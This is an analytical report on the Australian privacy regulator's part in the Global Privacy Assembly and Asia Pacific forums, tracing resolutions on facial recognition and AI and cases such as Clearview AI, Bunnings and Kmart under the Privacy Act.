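# The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner in the Global Privacy Assembly and its resolutions on artificial intelligence

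## The OAIC, the Global Privacy Assembly and the Asia Pacific forum

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is Australia's national regulator of privacy and freedom of information. It belongs to the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), a worldwide association of more than 130 privacy and data protection authorities, and to Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities (APPA), a smaller regional forum. Since 2018 the GPA has adopted a series of texts on artificial intelligence, none of which has legal force. The OAIC proposed some of them and played a smaller part in others. Each text therefore has to be examined separately to see whether it changed Australian practice or drew on it.

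The OAIC has no general mandate over AI. Its privacy powers come from the Privacy Act 1988, and it deals with an AI matter only when personal information is involved, such as when a company scrapes photographs to build a face-matching tool or a retailer trains a model on its customers' messages. A model that helps someone write malware but handles no personal information is a matter for other agencies. The Act defines personal information broadly, as information or an opinion about an identifiable person, whether or not it is true, so a chatbot's false claim about a named individual can fall under the Act, as can a customer record. The Act binds Australian Government agencies and, with some exceptions, businesses that turn over more than A$3 million a year.

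### How the GPA adopts a resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly first met in 1979 and was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners until 2019, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Bermuda. It is not a treaty body. Its *Rules and Procedures* (2024) treat it as an entity in its own right but defer the question of its legal status. To become a member, a public authority must supervise a privacy law as one of its main tasks and have suitable powers and independence.

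Members meet at least once a year. The host may add an open conference for companies, academics and civil society, but only members and observers may attend the closed session. There the members elect an Executive Committee, set up working groups and vote on resolutions. They have voted on resolutions routinely since 2003, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions*. The working groups, made up of volunteers from the member authorities, do much of the preparation. They take their mandate from the closed session and report back to it. For example, before the 2020 resolution on accountability in AI, the Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence (the AI working group) surveyed the members on practical measures and based its recommendations on their answers, as the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA 2020 Special Edition* (2020) recounts.

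A member or working group drafts a resolution, and the sponsor sends it to the chair of the Executive Committee at least eight weeks before the closed session so that members can read it and propose amendments. It needs at least four co-sponsors, as far as possible from different regions and legal traditions. Practice can be looser, since the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024), which amended the rules, lists only three. At the session, the sponsor answers questions and the members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a majority of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. Each country has one vote. If several authorities from one country attend, the national authority normally casts it, which for Australia means the OAIC.

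For a year after a resolution is adopted, its sponsor must provide a contact for members who want help putting it into practice. The rules also encourage members to tell the GPA's secretariat what they have done at home in response, but members do not have to act on the resolution or report back.

A typical GPA resolution has one part for outsiders and another for the regulators themselves. In November 2026 the GPA adopted a resolution on AI in education. *AI and Education*, a summary by the French data protection authority, CNIL, lists eleven principles for those who build or use such tools and six commitments by the authorities. One commitment is to encourage members to use the resolution in developing further guidelines. The resolution is thus meant to inform national guidance, but this depends on the authorities keeping that commitment.

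A regulator's role in producing a resolution therefore matters a good deal. A sponsor puts the draft forward, deals with amendments and defends the result, but it may act for itself or for a group. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which concerns training AI models, records that the OAIC submitted it in its own name and was its only sponsor. At the same session, the Canadian privacy commissioner's office submitted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) on behalf of the AI working group, so its content cannot simply be attributed to Canada. A co-sponsor publicly endorses a resolution by adding its name before adoption, but the listing does not show whether it rewrote much of the draft or only agreed to be named.

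Membership alone is much weaker evidence. The GPA prefers consensus and notes a dissent only when the dissenting member asks, so the record may not show whether an authority cared about a resolution or paid it little attention. The OAIC's membership when the GPA adopted a resolution shows, at most, that the OAIC did not ask for a dissent to be noted.

### The OAIC's offices in the GPA

The OAIC was most prominent in the GPA's management between 2018 and 2022. According to the OAIC, Angelene Falk, then both Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner, sat on the Executive Committee from October 2018 to October 2022. The committee runs the GPA between annual meetings and has seven seats, five for elected members and two for the hosts of the last and next meetings. Falk's four years match the limit in the current rules, which allow two consecutive two-year terms.

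From October 2019 Falk also chaired the Strategic Direction Sub-Committee, which advised on strategy and, from 2020, tracked what happened to resolutions after adoption. The five resolutions it was to follow up that year included the first on facial recognition, which Falk's own office, the OAIC, had sponsored.

The chair also gave the OAIC influence over the GPA's procedures. The OAIC and the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office, which then chaired the GPA, sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Joint Statements on Emerging Global Issues* (2020). The resolution, which is not about AI, gave the GPA a clear mechanism for issuing statements outside its annual session, which it had previously lacked. Under the current version, members have at least seven days to comment on a draft and then fourteen days to abstain or opt out. If more than a tenth of members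 do so, the statement cannot be issued in the GPA's name.

Two other connections have more to do with day-to-day regulation. The OAIC was an original signatory of the GPA's arrangement for cross-border enforcement, which began in October 2015. The OAIC says it used that arrangement and a separate bilateral agreement to open a joint investigation with its British counterpart in July 2020 into the facial recognition company Clearview AI. It also co-chaired the Digital Citizen and Consumer Working Group with Canada's privacy commissioner, which dealt with the overlap between privacy, competition and consumer law. It is unclear whether the OAIC still co-chairs the group, because the account that lists it as co-chair dates from about 2023. The group reported to the APPA forum in Sydney that year but was not among the GPA groups that reported to the Macao forum in November 2025. It may have wound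 up by then, or nobody may have been available to speak.

Carly Kind, Privacy Commissioner since February 2024, had no seat on the Executive Committee going into the November 2026 conference. The Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Newsletter June* (2026) announced that Guernsey's commissioner had joined the committee in the middle of the year. The other members listed on the Assembly's *Executive Committee* page came from Canada, Bulgaria, Jersey, South Africa, South Korea and Dubai. At the conference in Brussels, a privacy leader from Australia joined a panel on protecting children from online harm, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). The OAIC could write resolutions without a seat, since any member may submit one, and it sponsored the training resolution three years after Falk had left the committee.

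### APPA as a place for exchange

APPA was formed in 1992, and the OAIC describes itself as a founding member. Its members meet twice a year to compare new laws, cases and guidance, and they end each forum by approving a communiqué, a public summary of their discussions. The 2023, 2025 and 2026 forums produced no binding rules or anything resembling a GPA resolution.

The 60th forum, which the OAIC hosted in Sydney from 30 November to 1 December 2023, was fairly typical. Eighteen members attended, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland's *The 60th APPA Forum* (2023). On the first day they heard from APPA's working groups, and each authority then reported on the past six months in its own jurisdiction. That discussion included AI governance policies, biometrics, children's privacy and deceptive design. Sarah Ghali, an assistant commissioner at the OAIC, moderated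 a panel on how privacy regulators can work with regulators in other fields. The second day consisted mostly of reports from international networks, including the GPA and four of its working groups. The members approved the communiqué and could attend an optional event on AI with industry and academics. The OAIC also opened and closed the meeting, but it did not lead a panel on AI.

AI had become more prominent by the 64th forum, which fifteen members attended in Macao in November 2025. The Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities' *APPA 64 Communique* (2025) records a session on the role of data protection authorities in the age of AI and another in which academics and companies gave their views. The GPA's AI working group also reported. The forum concluded, in very general terms, that regulators should seek a balance between compliance and support for new technology. The communiqué lists the OAIC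 as an attendee but attributes no particular contribution to it. The OAIC may well have spoken about AI in its jurisdiction report, but the communiqué does not break those reports down by country.

The June 2026 forum in Hong Kong discussed agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. After two expert presentations, the Hong Kong and Singapore commissioners led a roundtable on whether existing privacy frameworks can cope with the risks of these systems. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Hosts the 65th Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum* (2026), a statement by the Hong Kong regulator, reports the question but no agreed answer. It does not mention the OAIC. Because a host's press statement naturally focuses on the host, the omission is only weak evidence that the Australians did not speak, though nothing in the statement suggests that they led the discussion.

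APPA could still influence AI guidance, because regulators who hear about each other's problems twice a year may end up writing similar advice. Such influence is harder to trace than a GPA resolution, which has a fixed text and a list of sponsors.

### The Australian rules, and two gaps

Any such text can affect an Australian company only through the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), the binding rules in the Privacy Act. Four of them are the most relevant to AI.

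Under APP 3, an organisation may collect personal information only where this is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities, and only by lawful and fair means. It must collect the information from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. It generally also needs consent to collect sensitive information, which includes health information and biometric templates. Scraping images of strangers' faces from the web is difficult to justify under nearly all of these requirements.

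Under APP 6, an organisation that collected information for one purpose may use it for another only if the person consents or an exception applies. The most important exception applies when the person would reasonably expect the new use and the new purpose is related to the old one (directly related, if the information is sensitive). A company that already holds old customer service chats still needs consent or an exception before it can train a model on them.

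APP 10 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to keep the personal information it collects, uses or discloses accurate, which is difficult for systems that generate plausible but false statements about people. APP 11 requires reasonable steps to protect information against misuse, loss and unauthorised access, and to destroy or de-identify it once the organisation no longer needs it. Destroying or de-identifying information is fairly easy in a database but much harder in a trained model, where there may be no single record of what the model has learned about a person.

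A newer duty covers automated decisions directly. *The ADM moment* (Min) describes how, from 10 December 2026, an organisation must explain in its privacy policy how its software uses personal information to make, or play a substantial part in, decisions that significantly affect people. The Privacy Commissioner discussed the new provisions, APPs 1.7 to 1.9, two days before that date in *Bringing transparency to invisible decisions* (Kind, 2026).

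GPA texts often use concepts that do not fit the Privacy Act. The third principle of the 2026 resolution on AI in education, for instance, includes the phrase "legal basis". In European law this refers to Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows an organisation to process personal data only on one of six grounds: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not override. The Privacy Act has no general test of this kind. An Australian company may collect ordinary personal information only if it is reasonably necessary for its functions, but the company has considerable say over what those functions are. It does not generally have to weigh its interests against those of the individual. The OAIC therefore has to translate GPA advice that developers establish a lawful basis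 into the terms of APPs 3 and 6.

Australian law also lacks a general right to erasure, so an Australian whose photographs ended up in a training set cannot rely on one to have them deleted. Article 17 of the European regulation gives people a right, subject to conditions, to have an organisation delete their data. In Australia, people can ask to see their information and have it corrected, and APP 11 requires organisations to dispose of information they no longer need. The OAIC can also order an organisation to destroy information after finding a breach.

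Both gaps may narrow under a second round of privacy reform, for which the Attorney-General's Department released draft legislation in August 2026. Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* lists a right to erasure and a requirement that organisations assess whether their handling of data is fair and reasonable. A fairness test would add some of the weighing that Australian law now lacks, though it would not be equivalent to a list of lawful grounds. The proposals were released for consultation and do not change what the OAIC can enforce today.

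### Telling influence from coincidence

In its international strategy, the OAIC (2020) undertook to consider international best practice when it writes guidance and takes regulatory action, and to shape the global debate. The strategy states intentions, and evidence that a particular resolution affected a particular piece of guidance, or the reverse, could come from explicit citation, shared wording and timing.

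Explicit citation is the best of these. If an OAIC guide cites a GPA resolution as the source of a recommendation, or a resolution refers to an OAIC decision, the writers at least had the earlier text in mind. Even so, the citation may be a courtesy, added to advice that would have been the same without it.

Shared wording needs more careful interpretation because privacy regulators have used the same vocabulary for decades. Two documents that both call for transparency and data minimisation may have been written independently. An unusual phrase in both, or the same points in the same unusual order, is stronger evidence that one drew on the other. When the OAIC sponsored the resolution and also wrote the guidance, a match may only reflect its work on both, and it does not show which text came first.

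Timing is the weakest evidence that a resolution influenced guidance. Guidance that appears a month after a resolution may have been in preparation for a year, and both may be responses to the same new product. Dates are more useful for ruling influence out, since a resolution cannot have shaped guidance that was finished before the resolution was drafted. The adoption date is too late for this test because members normally receive the draft about eight weeks earlier, and a sponsor will have known about it for longer.

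## The facial recognition resolutions of 2020 and 2022

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a biometric template, a mathematical representation of the face's distinctive features, and compares it with one or more other templates. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as when a passport gate checks whether a traveller's face matches the photograph in their passport. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the software compares an unknown face with every template in a database, such as a shop's list of banned people.

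People who verify their identity through facial recognition usually know about the check and can agree to it. But a shop that wants to recognise a few banned customers has to scan everyone who walks in, and it is rarely practical to ask each person for consent first.

### The 2020 resolution

The OAIC and the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office were the two sponsors of the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Eleven authorities co-sponsored it, including those of Canada, France, Japan, Mexico and Burkina Faso. Steve Wood, a deputy commissioner at the British office, presented it to the closed session on 15 October 2020, and the members adopted it by consensus (Global Privacy Assembly, 2020). The session report does not describe how the two sponsors divided the drafting.

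The members accepted that facial recognition could benefit security and public safety, but worried that it could also enable widespread surveillance, give biased results and lead to decisions about people who did not know a system had scanned them. They were particularly concerned about live identification in public places, pandemic uses such as spotting people who had broken quarantine, and the matching of photographs against databases compiled from sources such as social media. They also feared that organisations would put existing systems to unforeseen uses.

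The resolution then reiterates the importance of six things:

1. privacy by design, meaning that developers build in protections from the start;
2. necessity and proportionality;
3. transparency, accountability and rights for individuals, including where police use the technology;
4. fairness;
5. an ethical approach to biometric data;
6. legal frameworks that are fit for purpose.

Most of these are too general to settle a real case. The second constrains organisations more, because it rules out facial recognition where they could reasonably achieve their purpose by less intrusive means. But the members did not explain how to judge that. They asked the enforcement and AI working groups to consider where the risks were greatest and to develop agreed principles for the GPA to adopt at its 2021 session.

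### Clearview AI and 7-Eleven

The OAIC and the British regulator began a joint investigation of Clearview AI in July 2020, three months before the closed session, and finished it after the session. Clearview, an American company, had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites, made facial templates from them and offered police forces a tool to search them.

The OAIC made its determination on 14 October 2021, almost exactly a year after the session. It found that Clearview had collected Australians' sensitive information without consent and by unfair means, and it ordered the company to stop and to destroy what it had collected from Australia. Clearview's database held at least three billion images, but nobody knew how many Australians were in it. In a speech reproduced in Jotup's *Biometrics Institute Asia-Pacific Conference 2024* (2024), Privacy Commissioner Carly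 Kind later cited the case as part of an "emerging picture" of how the Privacy Act applies to biometrics.

The investigation probably informed the resolution. The two offices that were investigating Clearview in July were the only sponsors in October, and the resolution's concern about databases compiled from social media closely matches Clearview's business, although it does not name the company. It is harder to say how much difference the investigation made, because Clearview had been in the news around the world since January 2020, and any regulator drafting a text on facial recognition that year would probably have mentioned scraped photographs. The resolution cannot have prompted the investigation. It could in principle have affected the outcome, but the OAIC already had the rules it needed in APP 3.

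The OAIC decided a second case in the same period, on 29 September 2021. The convenience store chain 7-Eleven had put tablets in about 700 stores for customer feedback surveys. The tablets photographed customers' faces as they answered, and the company used templates of the images to detect people who answered more than once. Customers had completed about 1.6 million surveys by March 2021. The OAIC found that 7-Eleven had collected sensitive information without consent or proper notice, and that the collection was not reasonably necessary for improving service in its stores. The OAIC was already weighing biometric collection against its business benefits a year before the GPA published its detailed principles. Biometric Update's *Australian privacy commissioner puts facial recognition on watch in new plan* later reported that the regulator was satisfied with 7-Eleven's response.

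### The 2022 principles

The working groups delivered their principles a year late, in October 2022, as the annex to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022). By then the OAIC was one of seven sponsors, with the authorities of the United Kingdom, Canada, Ontario, Japan and Switzerland and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and another sixteen authorities co-sponsored the resolution. The sponsors acted on behalf of the two working groups, whose joint sub-group had reviewed the literature and consulted members, developers, users, lawmakers and civil society. Because so many parties were involved, it would be wrong to attribute any particular sentence to the OAIC.

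The six principles are a lawful basis; reasonableness, necessity and proportionality; protection of human rights; transparency; accountability; and respect for all other data protection principles. They apply to companies and public bodies, including the police, and to developers and suppliers as well as users. They also cover software that infers someone's emotions or demographic characteristics from a face without trying to identify the person. The annex uses "should" throughout, with a reminder that many of its recommendations are legal requirements in some members' countries.

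The annex is much stricter than the 2020 text, especially on necessity and proportionality. To establish necessity, an organisation should define its purpose, show that facial recognition can achieve it and show that less intrusive means could not reasonably do so. This is a high threshold, and convenience or desirability does not meet it. To establish proportionality, the organisation should show that the benefits clearly outweigh the risk of harm. It should also decide how it will measure the benefits and how low they would have to be for it to switch the system off. One-to-many identification requires a clear public interest, and commercial gain alone will not generally qualify. The organisation should do all this before it buys or deploys a system, so that money already spent does not sway the decision.

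The passages on scraped images are worded more cautiously. The members advised organisations that many jurisdictions do not regard scraping images to build a facial recognition database as lawful, fair or transparent, but did not declare it unlawful everywhere. They also advised organisations not to assume that they may use public photographs for matching or training without people's knowledge and consent or another lawful basis. This advice agrees with the OAIC's finding against Clearview, but that is not good evidence that the finding shaped the annex. "Lawful", "fair" and "transparent" are also the terms of Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation, and several European authorities had acted against Clearview too.

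The resolution's references give little evidence of Australian influence. It cites guidance from Canada, the United Kingdom, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the European data protection bodies, but no Australian document. It mentions regulators' investigations and orders only in general terms.

The members also promised to promote the principles, to "assess and review the real-world application" of them by developers and users, and to have the working groups report on progress to the 2023 session. It is unclear whether a systematic review took place. The resolution set no method for one and did not require the working groups to publish their findings. The OAIC did not refer to any review when it rewrote its guide in 2026. In Australia, the closest thing to a test of the principles is two disputes over the use of facial recognition in shops.

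### Bunnings and Kmart

Bunnings, a hardware chain, used facial recognition from 6 November 2018 to 30 November 2021, according to Gadens' *Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology found to breach the Privacy Act*. The system compared the face of everyone who entered against a database of people the company considered a risk, and alerted staff to a match. It deleted unmatched images after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*. OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool* puts the number of people scanned at "likely hundreds of thousands", in 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales, though a later OAIC statement gives 62.

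Kind determined on 29 October 2024 that Bunnings had breached the Privacy Act by collecting sensitive information without consent, not properly notifying its customers and not putting adequate privacy practices in place. She did not fine the company but ordered it to stop, to destroy the information after twelve months and to publish a statement about the breach (MinterEllison, *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach*). The OAIC published the determination on 19 November, and Bunnings (2024) announced the same day that it would ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision. The tribunal can reconsider the merits of a regulator's decision and replace it.

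According to Biometric Update's *Australia's OAIC rules on Kmart's use of facial recognition*, the department store chain Kmart used facial recognition in 28 stores from June 2020 to July 2022 to combat refund fraud. The system scanned everyone who entered and everyone who asked for a refund at the counter. ABC News' *Kmart broke privacy laws by using facial recognition technology, commissioner finds* (2025) put the number affected at "tens or hundreds of thousands". In the OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (26 August 2025), Kind found that Kmart had breached privacy law. Kind reasoned, as quoted in iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*, that the system may have been effective and convenient, but that this alone could not justify a reasonable belief that Kmart needed to scan every visitor.

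Wesfarmers, which owns Kmart and Bunnings, replied that threatening incidents related to refunds had risen by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025. The figure is weak evidence about facial recognition, since Kmart had stopped using it two years before that period began.

Both cases depended on exceptions to the rule that an organisation needs consent to collect sensitive information. The Act calls these exceptions "permitted general situations". One applies where an organisation reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to life, health or safety, and getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The other applies where it has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct and reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to take appropriate action.

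On 4 February 2026, the tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to give proper notice and should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment, but overturned the finding that Bunnings had needed consent. The OAIC acknowledged the reversal on consent the same day. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* confirms that Kind did not appeal, and the OAIC now treats the matter as concluded. Bunnings plans to resume using facial recognition from early 2027, beginning in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*.

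### Bunnings under the 2022 tests

Bunnings had switched its system off before the GPA adopted the annex, but applying the annex to the facts still shows how far the GPA's tests and Australian law agree. The facts below are the tribunal's findings, as set out in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the OAIC's current guide for retailers.

Bunnings had a clear purpose, to stop repeat offenders from stealing and from threatening or attacking people. Its records showed that staff in a store faced threats or abuse at least every two or three days. The system worked to some extent. When it recognised a known offender, staff could have the person removed before anything happened, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting people after a theft. Employees checked each match before acting on it. However, the system could recognise only a fairly small proportion of all offenders.

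Whether less intrusive means would have been enough depends on how Bunnings' purpose is described. If it wanted safer stores, a combination of more guards, better cameras, staff training and court orders against known offenders might have helped considerably. If it wanted to recognise repeat offenders as they entered, nothing else would have worked nearly as well. The annex has no rule on how narrowly an organisation may define its purpose. Kind considered facial recognition the most intrusive option and criticised its effect on everyone who entered. The tribunal concentrated on repeat offenders and found that no other measure could identify them in the same way. It also gave weight to the stores' size, multiple entrances and drive-in access, and to the axes and screwdrivers on their shelves.

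The public interest test is easier. Preventing theft mostly protects the company's income, which would not generally be enough under the annex, but protecting staff and customers from violence is a clear public interest. Reasonable people could differ on the balance of benefits and harms. Hundreds of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong had their faces scanned without proper notice, but the system kept almost all of the scans for only milliseconds, and nobody could reconstruct a face from a template. The tribunal thought these features limited the intrusion enough to make it proportionate.

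Bunnings would still not have met the annex's requirements, because it had not formally assessed the system before installing it. Under the GPA's second principle, an organisation must be able to demonstrate necessity and proportionality, and should assess both before buying a system. Australian law treats that failure separately, so the tribunal could find that the lack of a documented assessment breached APP 1 and still allow the collection under APP 3.

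| | Collecting the faces | Prior assessment | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 annex, applied to the facts | Arguable; depends on the purpose and on the weight given to brief scans | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Privacy Commissioner, 2024 | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Tribunal, 2026 | Permitted | Breach | Breach |

The Act's exceptions also set a somewhat easier test than the annex, because they depend on whether the organisation reasonably believed that facial recognition was necessary, rather than on whether it was.

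### What the tribunal did to the OAIC's reading

The tribunal accepted the OAIC's method of assessing whether the system was suitable, whether less intrusive alternatives were available and whether the intrusion was proportionate. It also agreed that scanning a face for even a few milliseconds counts as collecting personal information. A retailer therefore cannot avoid the Act by deleting the data quickly, although quick deletion can help justify the collection.

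The tribunal's decision changed how strictly the test applies. After the OAIC had found against two retailers in a row, Kind explained in *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society* that this did not amount to an effective ban. The tribunal has now shown that a shop can scan everyone who enters, without their consent, if its problems are serious enough. Kind has called the decision a useful case study "rather than a green light", and the unusual features of a Bunnings store support that reading. But Margarita Vladimirova of Monash University warned in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that it could lead to widespread use of the technology in shops and other privately owned spaces.

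Kmart's case will be the next test, and the Administrative Review Tribunal is due to hear it in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. The tribunal lists the Bunnings ruling as a guidance decision, so members who hear similar cases must take it into account. But preventing refund fraud is a weaker justification than preventing violence, and Kmart would also do worse than Bunnings under the GPA's annex because its reason for scanning was mainly commercial.

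### Traces of the resolutions in Australian guidance

The OAIC published the first edition of its retail guide on 19 November 2024, together with the Bunnings determination. Biometric Update's *New facial recognition guidance for Australia addresses privacy in retail environments* quotes the guide's aim of supporting "the appropriate use of sensitive information", a phrase close to the title of the 2022 resolution. The OAIC's *Facial recognition technology and privacy*, a one-page summary also from 2024, does not mention the resolution but includes two of its tests. Businesses may use the technology only if they cannot reasonably achieve the purpose by less intrusive means, and they should consider whether the benefits "clearly outweigh" the risks.

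The current guide, which the OAIC issued on 29 July 2026, lists the 2022 resolution at the end as its only international resource. However, none of the guide's 62 footnotes cites the resolution, so the OAIC does not attribute any particular advice to it.

The wording suggests a closer connection between the guide and the annex than the reference does. In both texts, software extracts a face's "distinct features" and compares the template with "pre-extracted" ones, which is unusual phrasing. Both also hold that convenience and desirability cannot establish necessity, that signs at the door are not generally enough by themselves, and that organisations should generally delete non-matching scans immediately. The guide also uses a European term, "Lawful basis for collection", as the heading for the Australian routes of consent, authorisation by law and the permitted general situations. The OAIC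 very likely drafted the guide with the annex, or notes from the work on it, to hand, and may have been reusing language that it had helped to write.

The OAIC's guide leaves out the parts of the annex that would most restrict a shop. The OAIC asks retailers whether there is a clear public interest, but does not warn them that commercial gain will not generally count as one. Nor does it ask them to set a level of benefit below which they would stop using the system.

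The resolutions are less visible in enforcement. The OAIC's public statements on the tribunal's decision and on the new guide refer to the Privacy Act and mention neither resolution. The tribunal's decision prompted the 2026 revision. On alternatives, for example, the OAIC now advises that the test is whether less intrusive methods could practically and effectively serve the same end, not whether another measure would be equally effective. It cites the Bunnings decision for this, even though the tribunal allowed the system partly because nothing else could achieve the same outcome. A retailer in Kmart's position could exploit that tension, and the GPA's annex would not resolve it.

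## The AI ethics declaration of 2018 and the generative AI resolution of 2023

The OAIC helped to lead the GPA's work on facial recognition, but it played a much smaller part in the general AI texts that members adopted between 2018 and 2023. European authorities led on most of them. The OAIC sponsored none and probably co-sponsored only one, on accountability. The two AI guides it published in October 2024 address many of the same topics.

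### The 2018 declaration

On 23 October 2018, at their annual conference in Brussels, the members adopted the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They endorsed six principles:

1. fairness and respect for human rights, which includes using data in line with people's reasonable expectations and the original purpose of collection;
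2. accountability for the effects of AI, through audits, monitoring and impact assessments;
3. transparency, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it is for;
4. "ethics by design", meaning that developers build in privacy and assess the likely effects from the start of a project;
5. empowerment of individuals, including at least a right to challenge automated decisions that significantly affect them;
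6. reduction of unlawful bias and discrimination.

The principles in the 2018 declaration were broad enough for almost any privacy regulator to accept. The declaration's more lasting result was a permanent AI working group, which the members set up to promote the principles and develop further guidance. The group prepared the later resolutions on accountability, generative AI and employment.

The French, Italian and European Union authorities wrote the declaration, and fourteen others co-sponsored it, including those of Canada, Hong Kong and the Philippines. The OAIC was neither an author nor a co-sponsor, although Falk joined the Executive Committee that month. The OAIC later belonged to the working group. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) lists it among about forty members, along with the regulators of New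 South Wales and Queensland, but does not attribute any particular task to it. As a member, the OAIC could comment on drafts, but it may not have done so.

### The 2020 resolution on accountability

Two years later the members tried to turn the second principle into practical steps. Of the 38 authorities that had answered the working group's survey, 68% had no laws or guidelines specifically on accountability in the use of AI. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) urged organisations to consider twelve measures.

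Before using an AI system, an organisation should assess its effects on human rights and test it for accuracy, security and bias. It should keep records of this work and disclose the results of its assessments, the fact that it uses AI, the data the system uses and the logic involved. Anyone affected by an automated decision should be able to raise concerns with an identified person, get an explanation in plain language and ask for human intervention. The organisation should also monitor the system continuously, provide a channel for whistleblowers and be ready for audits.

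Most members who responded to the survey had thought it important to hold organisations liable when an AI system failed, and to accredit or certify AI systems. The twelve measures include neither, although the members did encourage governments and others to work on certification. Only a minority of respondents thought organisations in their own jurisdictions were ready for most of what the survey proposed.

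The main sponsors were the authorities of Hong Kong, Colombia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Hong Kong's commissioner co-chaired the working group at the time, according to PCPD (2020). The published copies conflict on whether the OAIC was a co-sponsor. The copy on the Hong Kong regulator's website and the Spanish version, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolución adoptada sobre la rendición de cuentas responsable [y demostrable]* (2020), name it among thirteen co-sponsors. A copy of the Global Privacy Assembly text on the Polish regulator's website lists only twelve and omits the OAIC. The French version, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Résolution sur la responsabilisation dans le développement et l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2020), also omits it, with Canada listed directly after Argentina.

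The OAIC probably co-sponsored the resolution. The two English lists of sponsors are identical except that the longer one, hosted by one of the main sponsors, includes the OAIC. This suggests that the OAIC signed up after an earlier version had circulated, so it was probably not one of the main drafters.

### The two resolutions of October 2023

By 2023 the working group was worried that companies were releasing generative AI systems to the public without first assessing the risks. It drafted the *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), which the Assembly's members adopted on 20 October 2023. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, was the only sponsor. The nineteen co-sponsors included the authorities of the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong. The OAIC did not sponsor or co-sponsor the resolution.

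The members applied nine established principles to generative AI:

| Principle | Main expectation of developers, providers and deployers |
|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Have a legal basis even for public data |
| Purpose and use limitation | Keep to specific, legitimate purposes and people's reasonable expectations |
| Data minimisation | Train on personal data only if the system's purpose requires it |
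| Accuracy | Use reliable, representative data and filter out false or misleading content |
| Transparency | Document where training data came from and explain how and why personal data is used |
| Security | Guard against attacks that hijack a system or extract its training data |
| Privacy by design and default | Assess privacy risks at every stage of a system's life |
| Rights of data subjects | Enable people to see, correct and erase their data where the law gives them that right |
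| Accountability | Keep technical documentation and allow external audits |

Under the first and most specific principle, an organisation must identify a legal basis, where the law requires one, for collecting data to develop a system, for the datasets used to train, validate and test it, for people's interactions with it, and for the content it generates. A company might therefore have a basis for answering a customer's question through a chatbot but not for adding the question to its next training set. The qualification "where required under relevant legislation" accommodates countries such as Australia, which has no general requirement of this kind.

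The members committed to enforcing privacy law against generative AI and sharing developments through the working group, and called on one another to coordinate enforcement. They also agreed to consider an interim report in 2024 and further resolutions in 2025, when the OAIC submitted one on training AI models.

At the same session, the members adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023). The British, German and Italian authorities sponsored it for the working group, with twelve co-sponsors. The OAIC was again neither a sponsor nor a co-sponsor. The members warned that consent is a weak basis for using workers' data, since a worker may not feel free to refuse an employer. They called for meaningful human review of decisions made with AI and said that in most cases employers should not be allowed to use AI to infer workers' emotions.

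The OAIC could do little about much of this because the Privacy Act generally exempts a private employer's handling of its employees' records where it relates directly to their employment. The exemption does not cover unsuccessful job applicants, so the OAIC has more scope to act on recruitment software than on software that monitors staff.

### The data scraping statements

On 24 August 2023, the OAIC and eleven other authorities from the GPA's enforcement working group issued a joint statement making more specific demands about data scraping, the automated copying of information from websites. They spoke for themselves rather than for the whole GPA, so the statement is better evidence of the OAIC's views than a resolution adopted by consensus.

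The signatories addressed the statement mainly to social media companies and other websites that host personal information, rather than to the scrapers. They expected these companies to protect users from unlawful scraping, for example by limiting how many profiles one account can view, detecting and blocking bots, and taking legal action against scrapers. They also warned that mass scraping can be a data breach that companies must report. They sent the statement to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X and asked for a response.

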